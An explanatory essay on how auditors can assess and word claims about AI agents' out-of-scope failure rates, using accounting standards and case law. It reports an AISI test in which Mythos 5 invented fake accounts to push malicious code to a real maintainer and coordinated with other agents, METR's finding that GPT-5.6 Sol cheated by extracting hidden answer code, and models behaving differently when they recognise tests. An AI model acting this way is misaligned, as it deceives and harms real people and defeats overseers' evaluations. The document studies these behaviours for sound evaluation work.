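In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test that gave clear counts but no clear rate. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of how well models can attack simulated computer networks. AISI ran seven models on two such networks, 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

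In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small counts, gives a 95% range of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The arithmetic is correct, but 8.2% is not an estimate of how either of the models involved behaves. AISI's figures, together with the breakdown for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), allow a separate calculation for each:

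| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models. If it had used all 122 on Mythos 5 and the model had behaved as before, the rate would have been about 21%. The other five models' clean records are also weaker evidence than they seem. If AISI split the 44 runs about equally among them, each model had around nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

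The comparison between models also depends on what is counted. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, but AISI explains that the actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The counts therefore do not show that Mythos 5 is more than eight times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", and adds that AISI's report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions.

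Even the separate intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. An unsanctioned action in one run could therefore make such actions more likely in later runs, so the second step in the derivation of Claim B's limit does not hold. More runs of this sort would narrow the calculated interval without improving the estimate much.

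The test also differed from ordinary use in several ways. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The agents had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

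These conditions were reasonable for testing the limits of what the models could do. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Its findings show that the behaviour is possible, but an insurer who used the 8.2% figure to set a premium would be treating the result of one unusual test as a forecast.

### One model, three time horizons

A scoring rule can change a result far more than chance does. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this measure is the estimated time people would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

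GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

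- Counting every cheating attempt as a failure, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving the cheating attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

The first interval covers sampling error, the variation expected because METR tested a limited number of tasks and attempts, but not the choice of rule. Testing more tasks could narrow the range of 5 to 40 hours, but would not settle whether 11.3 or 270 hours was the better answer, because the two calculations measure different things. Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether the model will finish a job in the permitted way, but some of it may count as success if the concern is what the model can achieve by any means.

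Leaving out the disputed attempts removes useful evidence. It left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. The excluded attempts are also not a random sample, since a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it cannot solve honestly.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. This conclusion is an expert opinion that draws on the measurements, and METR presents it separately from them.

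The same difficulty could arise with the agent in Claim B. Suppose it completed no out-of-scope action in 1,000 runs, but its filter blocked an attempt in 12 of them. The upper limit on the rate is 0.3% if only completed actions count, but if blocked attempts count too, the rate is 1.2%, with an interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. Both figures are correct, but a customer who may later switch off the filter needs the one that includes blocked attempts.

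### From the tested tasks to real use

Claim C applies the same 0.3% limit to real use, which may differ from the test in ways that affect the agent's behaviour. A confidence interval describes how much the result might vary if someone repeated the same test, so it does not account for differences between the test and the customer's office.

The mix of tasks is one such difference. Suppose the agent acts out of scope in 0.1% of ordinary tasks, but in 5% of tasks that it cannot complete with the permissions it has. If 1% of the test consists of tasks it cannot complete, the overall failure rate in the test is about 0.15%. If they make up 10% of customers' requests, the rate in use is about 0.59%, or 59,000 events in 10 million tasks, even though the agent behaves the same way on each kind of task. At a rate of 0.15%, the agent would also have a better than one in five chance of completing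 1,000 test runs without a failure.

A statistician who knows the mix of tasks in both the test and real use can correct for this by weighting each type of task by its share of real use. The correction works only for types that appeared in the test often enough to have a measured rate, so it can't estimate how the agent behaves on shared drives if nobody tested it there.

Safeguards are another difference, and their effect is hard to calculate. Suppose the developer tests the agent with its filter off and finds that it attempts a forbidden command in 2% of tasks. In a separate test, the filter misses one forbidden command in 200. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%, well below the limit in Claim C.

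This assumes that the agent tries once and gives up. If it tries 50 different commands, and the filter has the same chance of missing each one, at least one gets through about 22% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.44%, which is above the limit. The persistence in this example is realistic. The Hacker News reports that in AISI's test, the Mythos 5 agent went through three versions of its malicious code, replacing each after someone exposed it.

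Small changes to what a model knows can also alter its behaviour greatly. After AISI's incident, Anthropic replayed the most serious run many times from a particular point. Mythos 5 started the attack on the software project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When the researchers warned the model in its notes that its actions could harm real people, the figure fell to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once an attack was under way, the model abandoned it of its own accord in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that its targets were real raised this to 5%.

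Mythos 5 therefore has at least three rates for closely related behaviour: 21% of AISI's original runs, 83% of the replays, and 13% of replays with a warning. These rates are consistent because the first covers whole runs and any unsanctioned action, while the other two start from a point when the model had already found its target. A customer's rate could be lower than all three if its tasks never lead the agent to such a point.

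Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, ran their own replays. They edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its work, just before the malicious code went in, and used a simulator with no internet access in place of the outside world. They applied up to 16 edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay they observed with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

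Three out of 25 is 12%, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that such an instruction would normally appear in the prompt and not in a summary of earlier work, so the result may not show how the model would treat an ordinary instruction from a customer.

The researchers also asked the models whether continuing would harm real people. Six of the seven often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm. A developer therefore cannot estimate its agent's behaviour by asking the agent what it would do. The finding depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

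### Models that recognise a test

Estimates of behaviour become less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The model could behave better than it would in use because it expects to be judged, or worse because it believes that no real person will suffer. Testing more often will not remove the resulting error.

To see how large the first effect might be, suppose the agent recognised 80% of its 1,000 runs as tests and always behaved well in those. Only the other 200 runs would show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the upper limit for those would be 3/200, or 1.5%. If it recognised every run, there would be no upper limit. This calculation requires knowing how many runs the agent recognised. Its written reasoning can reveal some of them, but a model may suspect a test without writing that it does.

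In AISI's replays, Järviniemi and colleagues left out the results for GPT-6 Astra because the model was too aware of the simulation for them to trust their conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think its improvement over earlier Anthropic models may be partly due to its greater awareness that its alignment might be under evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Either explanation is consistent with zero attacks, but only better training would give a customer reason to expect similar behaviour in real use.

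METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehave much less in tests, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a drop in observed misbehaviour is weak evidence of improvement until someone has ruled out that the tests are missing more of it.

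Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. Even if an agent attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, as its developer might argue, it could think the same of a real target. Mythos 5 did so in AISI's test, where the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often supported this belief with poor arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Some models have also written that they were in a simulation when customers were using them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. This is sensible, although the frequency of misbehaviour in such a test is a poor guide to its frequency in use.

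### Forecasting behaviour that nobody has seen

Some failures are so rare that they are unlikely to appear in a test of practical size. Suppose one agent acts out of scope at random in one task in 20,000. Another always does so when a folder contains a certain kind of shortcut, which happens in one task in 20,000. Each has about a 95% chance of passing a test of 1,000 typical tasks, and each would cause about 500 events in 10 million tasks. But even a correct average rate would be of little use to a customer whose folders are full of these shortcuts, because the second agent would fail constantly there.

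Testers can try to forecast a rare event by dividing it into stages. They estimate how often a run reaches a dangerous situation, replay many runs from that situation to estimate how often the event follows, and multiply the two rates. If one of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had reached the point from which Anthropic started its replays, the estimated rate of attack would be 1/43 × 83%, or about 1.9%.

The second figure is precise, but the first is still uncertain. One run out of 43 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.4% to 12%, so the rate of attack could lie between about 0.3% and 10%, however many replays Anthropic ran. Anthropic also took the starting point for its replays from a run in which the model attacked. Other runs may reach a similar situation by a different path, and may be less likely to end in an attack.

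A forecast of this kind can include only the routes to failure that someone has thought of. Infobae reports that before July 2026, AISI had never seen an agent under test send real people messages meant to manipulate them, and Anthropic had not seen such severe dishonesty in any internal evaluation. A forecast of Mythos 5's behaviour based on those earlier tests would probably have included no stage in which the model invented a colleague to vouch for its code.

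## How an auditor should treat an estimate

An auditor who cannot certify Claims B and C may still be able to sign a useful statement about them. Accountants face the same problem every year, because a company's accounts contain many figures that nobody can look up. One example is depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company uses it. Suppose a company buys a delivery van for $40,000 and expects to sell it for $8,000 after eight years. It charges $4,000 a year against its profits. If it expects to sell the van for the same price after ten years, it charges only $3,200. For a company with 500 such vans, changing the estimate from eight years to ten would add $400,000 a year to reported profit without any change in the business.

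### What accountants answer for

In his 1937 address, Blough said accountants generally accepted that they were not responsible for the amount of depreciation, but had to determine that it rested on a reasonable policy, consistently maintained. An accountant who learned facts that made the charge look unreasonable should say so in the certificate. Some accountants had disclaimed all responsibility for whether the charge was adequate, and Blough doubted that this was proper. An AI auditor can likewise take responsibility for the basis of an estimate without guaranteeing the figure.

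Consistency mattered to Blough because investors compare one year with another. Some accountants argued that a company was consistent if it used one method throughout the year, even if it had used a different one the year before. Blough thought an accountant who failed to point out a material change of this kind was negligent and a party to misrepresentation.

AI developers can mislead readers in the same way. Suppose the agent's filter blocked a forbidden command in 12 of 1,000 runs of build 7.2 and 12 of 1,000 runs of build 7.3. If the developer counts blocked attempts for the old build but not for the new one, the published rate falls from 1.2% to zero even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. An auditor should insist on seeing the rate with and without blocked attempts for both builds.

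### Three ways to check an estimate

The modern rules for auditing estimates are in International Standard on Auditing 540 (ISA 540), which the IAASB revised in 2018. According to the IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, the revision was meant to make auditors more independent and sceptical. The board is now consulting accounting firms, regulators and academics for its *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026).

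AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019) reproduces the international text. It defines estimation uncertainty as "susceptibility to an inherent lack of precision in measurement". It requires auditors to use at least one of three approaches: look at later events, test how the company made its estimate, or make their own estimate. They can combine these or use a different one for each assumption.

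Later events sometimes show whether an estimate was accurate. If a company sells its whole stock of a discontinued product soon after the year ends, the sale may give an auditor enough evidence of what the stock was worth. But some outcomes take years to emerge, and circumstances may change between the date of the estimate and the event.

For the agent, the auditor can compare the estimate with logs of real use. Suppose the auditor takes a random sample of 5,000 customer tasks from the first month after release and finds out-of-scope actions in nine. That rate, 0.18%, is consistent with Claim C, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.09% to 0.34%, so the true rate could still be above 0.3%. If the auditor instead sampled 10,000 tasks and found out-of-scope actions in 18, the interval would narrow to about 0.11% to 0.28%, which would support the claim for that month and that build.

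This approach requires access to customers' logs, which METR, for example, does not have at Anthropic. It also gives an answer only after customers have been exposed to the risk. A developer can limit the damage by releasing the agent to a few customers first.

An auditor who cannot wait can test how the developer made the estimate. ISA 540 divides this work into the method, the data and the significant assumptions. Data include direct observations and what a well-established technique derives from them. Interpretations that need more judgement count as assumptions. In Claim B, the 1,000 logs are data, but their completeness is an assumption. The auditor checks whether the arithmetic is correct, the method suits the purpose, and the data are relevant and reliable.

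The standard also requires auditors to consider whether the assumptions agree with those the company uses elsewhere. When estimating the failure rate, a developer might assume that the agent lacks the necessary permissions for 1% of customers' tasks, while its support department plans for 10%. The auditor should ask which figure the developer believes.

An auditor can also test an estimate with a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the answer changes under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different scoring rule for an AI evaluation. METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.3 hours to more than 270, show how large the effect can be. An auditor who finds such a gap should report it even if the developer's rule is defensible.

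Finally, auditors can make their own estimate, using a different model, different assumptions or the help of a specialist. The estimate may be a single figure or a range, but a range may include only amounts that the evidence supports and the auditors consider reasonable. They do not need separate evidence for every value in the range, and evidence that both ends are reasonable is normally enough.

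For the agent, this means running independent tests. Suppose the auditor writes 500 new tasks and the agent acts out of scope in four of them. The failure rate is 0.8%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.0%. The developer found no failures in 1,000 runs, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should find out why the results differ rather than average them. The new tasks may be harder, or the developer may have trained the agent on tasks similar to those in its own tests.

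### When every choice favours the developer

Under ISA 540, auditors must look for bias in a company's judgements even if each judgement is reasonable. One sign of bias is that the company works out a sensible range for each of several assumptions and then chooses the most favourable end every time.

Defensible assumptions can produce very different estimates. Suppose an AI grader finds no out-of-scope actions in 1,000 runs, made up of ten repeats of each of 100 scenarios. Earlier tests suggest that the correlation between repeats is between 0.1 and 0.5, and that the grader misses between 11% and 33% of out-of-scope actions. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6% if both values are at the low end of their ranges, and about 2.4% if both are at the high end. If a developer publishes only the lower figure, the auditor should ask it to explain each assumption and disclose the higher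 figure, even though the arithmetic is correct and the assumptions are defensible.

If a company has not taken proper steps to understand the uncertainty in its estimate, the auditor first asks it to do more work, such as a sensitivity analysis. If the response is inadequate, the auditor makes an independent estimate where practicable, and otherwise considers whether to qualify or disclaim the opinion.

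An auditor should not reject an estimate just because its range is wide. Under ISA 540, a reasonable range may be several times the amount that would normally count as material, especially in banking and insurance. Disclosure then becomes more important, because readers need to know how uncertain the figure is. In some cases, however, the uncertainty is too great for anyone to make a reasonable estimate.

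### Opinions about the future

If the developer makes Claim C before release, the auditor also has no logs of real use to examine. Accountants have a separate standard for examining predictions, ISAE 3400, which IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022) reproduces. ISAE 3400 distinguishes a forecast, which rests on what management expects to happen, from a projection, which includes hypothetical assumptions about what might happen. A developer's estimate for its expected customers would be a forecast, while an estimate of what would happen if every customer switched off the filter would be a projection.

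Under ISAE 3400, auditors give a positive opinion that the company calculated and presented the forecast properly from its assumptions. They normally give only a negatively worded conclusion on the assumptions themselves, as in limited assurance. They do not give an opinion on whether the predicted results will occur, and they must warn readers that the actual results are likely to differ, perhaps materially, and may fall outside any range the forecast gives.

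The standard requires auditors to consider how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were and how far ahead the new one extends. For a new product, it suggests a short forecast period divided into weeks or months. This is good advice for AI agents, which may change several times a year. Auditors must refuse or withdraw from the work if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic or if they believe the forecast will be inappropriate for its intended use.

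Outside accounting, ISO/IEC 17029, an international standard for bodies that check claims, makes a similar distinction between past and future. BBSQ's *Conformity assessment* (2022), a draft national standard from the Bahamas, reproduces its text. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results already obtained is truthful, while validation confirms only that a claim about projected outcomes is plausible. ISO/IEC 17029 lists artificial intelligence among its possible new applications. A draft ISO standard on sustainability reporting (2024) makes the same distinction.

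The auditor must label each statement as a validation or a verification and describe the supporting data as historical, projected or hypothetical, so that readers can tell whether the auditor has confirmed a record or judged a prediction. The developer remains responsible for the claim, and the auditor is responsible for having enough evidence to support the statement. Blough divided responsibility for depreciation in much the same way.

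Claim A calls for verification, and Claim C calls for validation if the audit takes place before release. Claim B doesn't fit neatly into either category because it is about runs that nobody has carried out, but not about a particular future period. An auditor could verify its count and calculation, then give a separate opinion on whether the tested tasks represent the others.

According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2024), guidance for organisations that run conformity assessment programmes, a statement is normally issued once and has no period of validity. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is valid for a set period. For an AI agent that may change next week, a dated statement is less misleading than a certificate that appears to remain valid for years.

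### Where accounting is a poor guide

An accountant checking a van's expected life can look at hundreds of vans the company has already sold. AI developers have a much shorter record. Suppose the agent's developer published 95% upper limits for four earlier builds, and all four proved correct when checked against later logs. A method that gave a wrong limit one time in five would pass the same check 41% of the time (0.8 to the power of 4). The auditor would need 59 correct limits in a row to rule out, at the usual 5% threshold, a method that is wrong more than one time in 20. With a new build every two months, this would take nearly ten years.

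The accuracy of past estimates is weaker evidence for the next one in AI auditing than in accounting. A van bought this year will probably wear out much like one bought last year, but a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, or recognise tests that its predecessor did not.

This also makes Blough's rule on consistency harder to follow. A developer that keeps the same test for years can compare its builds, but the test may stop measuring anything useful. One solution is to run both the old and new tests on the last build before the switch and the first build after it. Readers can then see how much of a change in the published rate came from switching tests.

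Companies also tend to discover errors in their depreciation estimates. If the company sells the van for $5,000 instead of the estimated $8,000, it discovers a $3,000 error. But if nobody notices an agent's out-of-scope action, nobody can use it to correct the estimate. An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test, whereas inspecting a van does not make it last longer.

Under ISA 540, an estimate is reasonable if it properly applies the relevant accounting rules, which cover the method, the chosen figure and the disclosures. The last difference is that no comparable rules exist for an agent's failure rate, so the auditor and the developer have to write criteria for the estimate and attach them to the report.

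### Wording for Claim B

A bad version of Claim B would read:

> We certify that the agent's rate of out-of-scope actions is below 0.3%.

This statement presents an estimate as a fact. It omits the build, the tasks and the confidence level, and a customer could easily read it as a promise about real use.

Even Claim B's phrase "on tasks like those tested" is too vague to sign, because it does not identify the other tasks. How the test tasks were chosen also matters. ISAE 3402, a standard on the controls of service companies, states that results from hand-picked items show nothing about the remaining items. IAASB contrasts this with sampling, which allows a conclusion about the whole. If testers chose the agent's 1,000 tasks because they looked interesting, the upper limit of 0.3% would not apply to any wider set of tasks.

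Suppose instead that the auditor drew the tasks at random from a library of 40,000, and that the filter blocked attempts in 12 runs. A better version would read:

> The developer ran build 7.3 of the agent on 1,000 tasks between 2 and 6 November 2026. We had drawn the tasks at random from the 40,000 office tasks in Annex 4, and the agent attempted each once, in a fresh copy of the test environment. We examined the logs and found no completed out-of-scope action, as defined in Annex 2. From this result, the developer estimates that the agent would act out of scope in 0% to 0.3% of the tasks in Annex 4. The upper figure is a 95% limit. If the true rate were 0.3% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs would be at most 5%. The estimate assumes that no run affected another and that the logs are complete. If the logs omit a fifth of out-of-scope actions, the limit is 0.375%. The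 filter blocked attempts in 12 runs. If these count as failures, the estimated rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 2.1%. In our opinion, the estimate is reasonable under the criteria in Annex 5. It applies only to build 7.3 with the settings in Annex 1. We did not test other kinds of task, shared drives, users who try to mislead the agent, or the agent without its filter. We express no opinion on the failure rate in customers' use.

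The random draw makes the upper limit valid for the whole library, even if many of its tasks resemble one another. If the developer had run 100 scenarios ten times each, the auditor would have to replace 0.3% with a figure such as 1.6% and state the assumed correlation. The results would then not support Claim B as the developer worded it, and the auditor should refuse to confirm it.

### Wording for Claim C

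A bad version of Claim C would read:

> Independent testing confirms that the agent will act out of scope in fewer than 0.3% of customers' tasks.

The test cannot confirm this, partly because customers' tasks may differ from those in the library. Suppose the agent lacked the necessary permissions for 50 of the 1,000 test tasks, or 5%. In records from an earlier build, such tasks make up about 10% of customers' requests. The worst case consistent with the clean test is that all failures occur on these tasks. The upper limit on their failure rate is about 3/50, or 6%. If they make up 10% of customers' requests, the overall limit is 0.6%, twice the figure in Claim C.

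The auditor should therefore refuse to support Claim C as it stands. The developer could replace it with a forecast of no more than 0.6%, on which the auditor might report as follows:

> We examined the developer's forecast that build 7.3 of its agent will act out of scope in no more than 0.6% of customers' tasks between 1 December 2026 and 28 February 2027. The developer is responsible for the forecast and for the assumptions in Annex 6. It based the forecast on 1,000 test runs, in which the agent completed no out-of-scope action, and on records of the tasks that customers gave build 7.2 in October. The 0.6% is a 95% upper limit, calculated by the method in Annex 5. The developer assumed that the agent will lack the necessary permissions for 10% of customers' tasks, compared with 5% in the test, and that it will handle each kind of task as it did in the test. If it lacks permissions for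 20% of tasks, the limit rises to 1.2%. In 30 test runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. We could not establish whether it recognised other runs as tests. We found nothing to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. In our opinion, the developer calculated the forecast correctly from them. The forecast does not apply after any change to the items in Annex 1, or to customers who switch off the filter. Nobody tested the agent on shared drives. The actual rate may differ materially from the forecast and may exceed 0.6%, and we express no opinion on whether the forecast will prove correct.

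The weakest part of this forecast is the assumption that the agent handles customers' tasks as it handled the test. If the agent's reasoning had mentioned a test in 800 runs instead of 30, the auditor could not sign this version. ISAE 3400 requires an auditor to give an adverse opinion or withdraw if they believe that a significant assumption is not a reasonable basis for the forecast.

### Certify, report, give an opinion or decline

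These examples suggest that an auditor deciding what to sign should divide the developer's claim into parts and choose a response to each.

| Response | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the count | The claim concerns past events, the parties fixed its terms in advance, and the auditor has examined the records | The logs of 1,000 runs contain no completed out-of-scope action |
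| Report the range | The tests used a random sample from a defined set, and another statistician could repeat the calculation | The agent would fail on 0% to 0.3% of the tasks in the library |
| Give an opinion on reasonableness | The result depends on assumptions that the records cannot settle but that other evidence supports | The forecast for the next three months has a reasonable basis |
| Decline | The assumptions are clearly unrealistic, essential evidence is missing, or the statement would mislead its intended readers | The agent will never cause a serious incident |

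One document may contain several of these responses, as the wording for Claim B does. The auditor should label each one so that readers do not assume the forecast is as certain as the count.

An auditor can decline to give an opinion without abandoning the work. If a practitioner cannot obtain the intended assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, ICAI requires them to disclaim an opinion or, where the law permits, withdraw. A disclaimer is often more useful to the public than a withdrawal because it can explain what was missing. If the auditor withdraws quietly, the developer may look for another auditor.

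### Will readers see only a pass?

One objection to the rule is that most people will ignore the range. Customers will read in a press release that an auditor has examined the agent's failure rate, and they will assume that the agent passed. The confusion over GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores showed that this fear is realistic.

Better wording can reduce the problem. The auditor can state the upper limit in the first sentence and express it as a number of events, such as "up to 30,000 out-of-scope actions in 10 million tasks". The contract can forbid the developer from quoting the result without the limit, the build and the date. ISO/IEC 17029 already requires auditing bodies to have rules on how clients refer to their statements. According to BBSQ's text, such a reference must be traceable to the original statement and must not misleadingly suggest that anyone has certified the product.

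The same standard covers new facts that emerge later. An auditor who learns in January that the agent's logs omitted file deletions must tell the developer and consider revising or withdrawing the statement. The auditor may also tell other interested parties that they can no longer rely on the statement. An auditor of a widely used agent should secure the right to give this warning publicly.

A careless reader may still mistake a reported range for a pass. But if auditors refused to report ranges, the developer's own figure would circulate without limits or conditions, and careful readers would be worse off. An auditor has good reason to decline when the intended readers are likely to misunderstand even a clear statement, for instance if the developer wants only a badge for its advertisements.

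### Does a regulator get a usable answer?

A second objection is that a regulator has to either allow a product or stop it, and may have little use for a range with a page of assumptions. If auditors refuse to certify that an agent is below 0.3%, the regulator may have to rely on the developer.

A regulator can get a yes-or-no answer by writing the threshold into the criteria. It might require the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to be below 0.3% in a test of 10,000 tasks drawn at random from a library that the developer has not seen. By the usual calculation, an agent would meet this criterion with up to 20 failures. The auditor could certify the number of failures and whether the agent met the criterion. The regulator, which has the authority to do so, would judge whether 0.3% is low enough.

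The number of runs matters as much as the threshold. A rule that required 1,000 runs without a failure would usually reject an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%. If the rule instead allowed up to 20 failures in 10,000 runs, the same agent would pass more than 99% of the time, while an agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass only about 4% of the time.

This does not help a regulator that must decide about real use before any has occurred. In that case, the auditor can report that the evidence is insufficient to answer the question and name the evidence that would be sufficient, such as a random sample of 10,000 tasks from a month's release to a few customers. The regulator could permit the limited release and postpone its decision on wider use. If it cannot wait, it can ask for an expert opinion, which the auditor should sign as an opinion, not a certificate.

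## Who is responsible when the statement is wrong

An auditor's responsibility depends on whether they sign a certificate or an expert opinion. Under the classical rule in Indian accountancy teaching, the signer of a certificate is responsible for the accuracy of its facts. The signer of a report, which expresses an opinion, is responsible for having a factual basis, giving an opinion consistent with it, and working with due care and skill, but does not promise that the opinion will prove right.

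### One error in each claim

Suppose an auditor has certified Claim A about the AI agent and reported on the other three claims, and each document contains one error.

| Claim | Error | Does the auditor answer for it under the classical rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A: no out-of-scope action in 1,000 logged runs | The certificate names build 7.3, but the logs came from build 7.2 | Yes, however carefully the auditor worked, because the certified fact is false |
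| B: the failure rate on similar tasks | The auditor divides 3 by 10,000 instead of 1,000 and reports an upper limit of 0.03% | Yes, because the opinion rests on a wrong calculation |
| C: the failure rate in real use | The auditor finds a forecast of at most 0.6% reasonable, but the actual rate is 0.9% | No, if the assumptions were reasonable and the work was sound |
| D: the safeguards are adequate | The auditor says the alerts meet the written criteria without checking whether they arrive at weekends | Yes, because the auditor did not take due care |

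The error in Claim B is easy to classify because anyone can redo the division. A disagreement over an assumption would be harder to classify. If the auditor had assumed a correlation of 0.1 between ten repeats of each scenario, the limit would be about 0.6%, while a critic who preferred 0.5 would get about 1.6%. The auditor would then have to show good grounds for choosing 0.1, but would not be at fault merely because the critic disagreed.

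The forecast in Claim C failed because the agent lacked the permissions it needed for 20% of customers' tasks instead of the assumed 10%. The auditor's report had warned that the limit would rise to 1.2% in that case. But if the developer's support department had been planning for 20% all along and the auditor never asked, the auditor's work was not sound.

If the weekend alerts in Claim D work, the careless opinion is correct by luck. The auditor has still worked badly, but nobody is likely to recover damages. Blackier and Paskell-Mede's *Auditor Liability in Canada* lists five things a claimant must prove to win a negligent misrepresentation case: a relationship that creates a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The classical rule covers only the second and third. It does not determine who can sue, a question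 that has occupied courts for much of the past century. None of the cases below involves AI, so their lessons for AI auditors are analogies.

### Fact and opinion in one certificate

Cardozo (1931) gave the judgment of New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, a lender's suit against a firm of accountants over a certificate that contained both a fact and an opinion. The firm had audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied it with 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet. The accountants certified that the balance sheet agreed with the company's accounts and that, in their opinion, it gave a true and correct view of the company's financial condition.

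The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added about $707,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger. A junior accountant included them in the total and put off checking them, and a jury could have found that nobody ever did. Nobody had told the accountants about the lender, which relied on one of the 32 copies and lost money when the company collapsed.

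Cardozo treated the two parts of the certificate differently. The accountants had claimed to know that the balance sheet agreed with the books. If it did not, they could be liable for deceit even if they had believed it did, because they did not have the knowledge they claimed. An honest opinion did not make them liable to the lender for deceit, but an expert's opinion could still be fraudulent if its grounds were so flimsy that the expert could not have believed it.

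This is close to the classical rule, although the reason is different. Cardozo faulted the accountants for pretending to know. An AI auditor who certifies that "the developer tested build 7.3" without examining any evidence of the build does the same. An auditor who certifies that each run's record shows the hash of build 7.3, and discloses relying on the developer's records, claims only what the auditor saw.

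The accountants said in their defence that they had examined a random sample of about 200 invoices, but they did not claim that it included any of the 17 behind the fictitious sales. Cardozo thought that sampling was probably good enough for sales entered in the usual way, but not for checking whether a suspicious entry had any sales behind it. He wrote that how far to look behind regular books was partly a matter of judgement, but whether an entry was really in them was not. Similarly, an AI auditor who reads 200 of the agent's 1,000 logs can form a view of how the agent behaves, but cannot certify from those 200 that the other 800 exist.

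### Who may rely on the statement

A jury had awarded the lender $187,576 for negligence. Cardozo and his colleagues rejected the award and ordered a new trial on the claim of fraud. They held that the accountants owed honesty to anyone the company might be expected to show the certificate to, but owed care only to the company that had hired them. Cardozo feared that if the duty of care extended further, a careless slip could create "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

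He distinguished an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy of the certificate. The certified weight was too high, so the buyer overpaid. The weighers were liable to the buyer because informing the buyer was the whole purpose of the job.

Many American courts have since adopted a middle position from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law. Under this rule, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can be liable to a limited group of people whom they intend to guide or know their client intends to guide. The loss must arise from the transaction the supplier had in mind or a substantially similar one.

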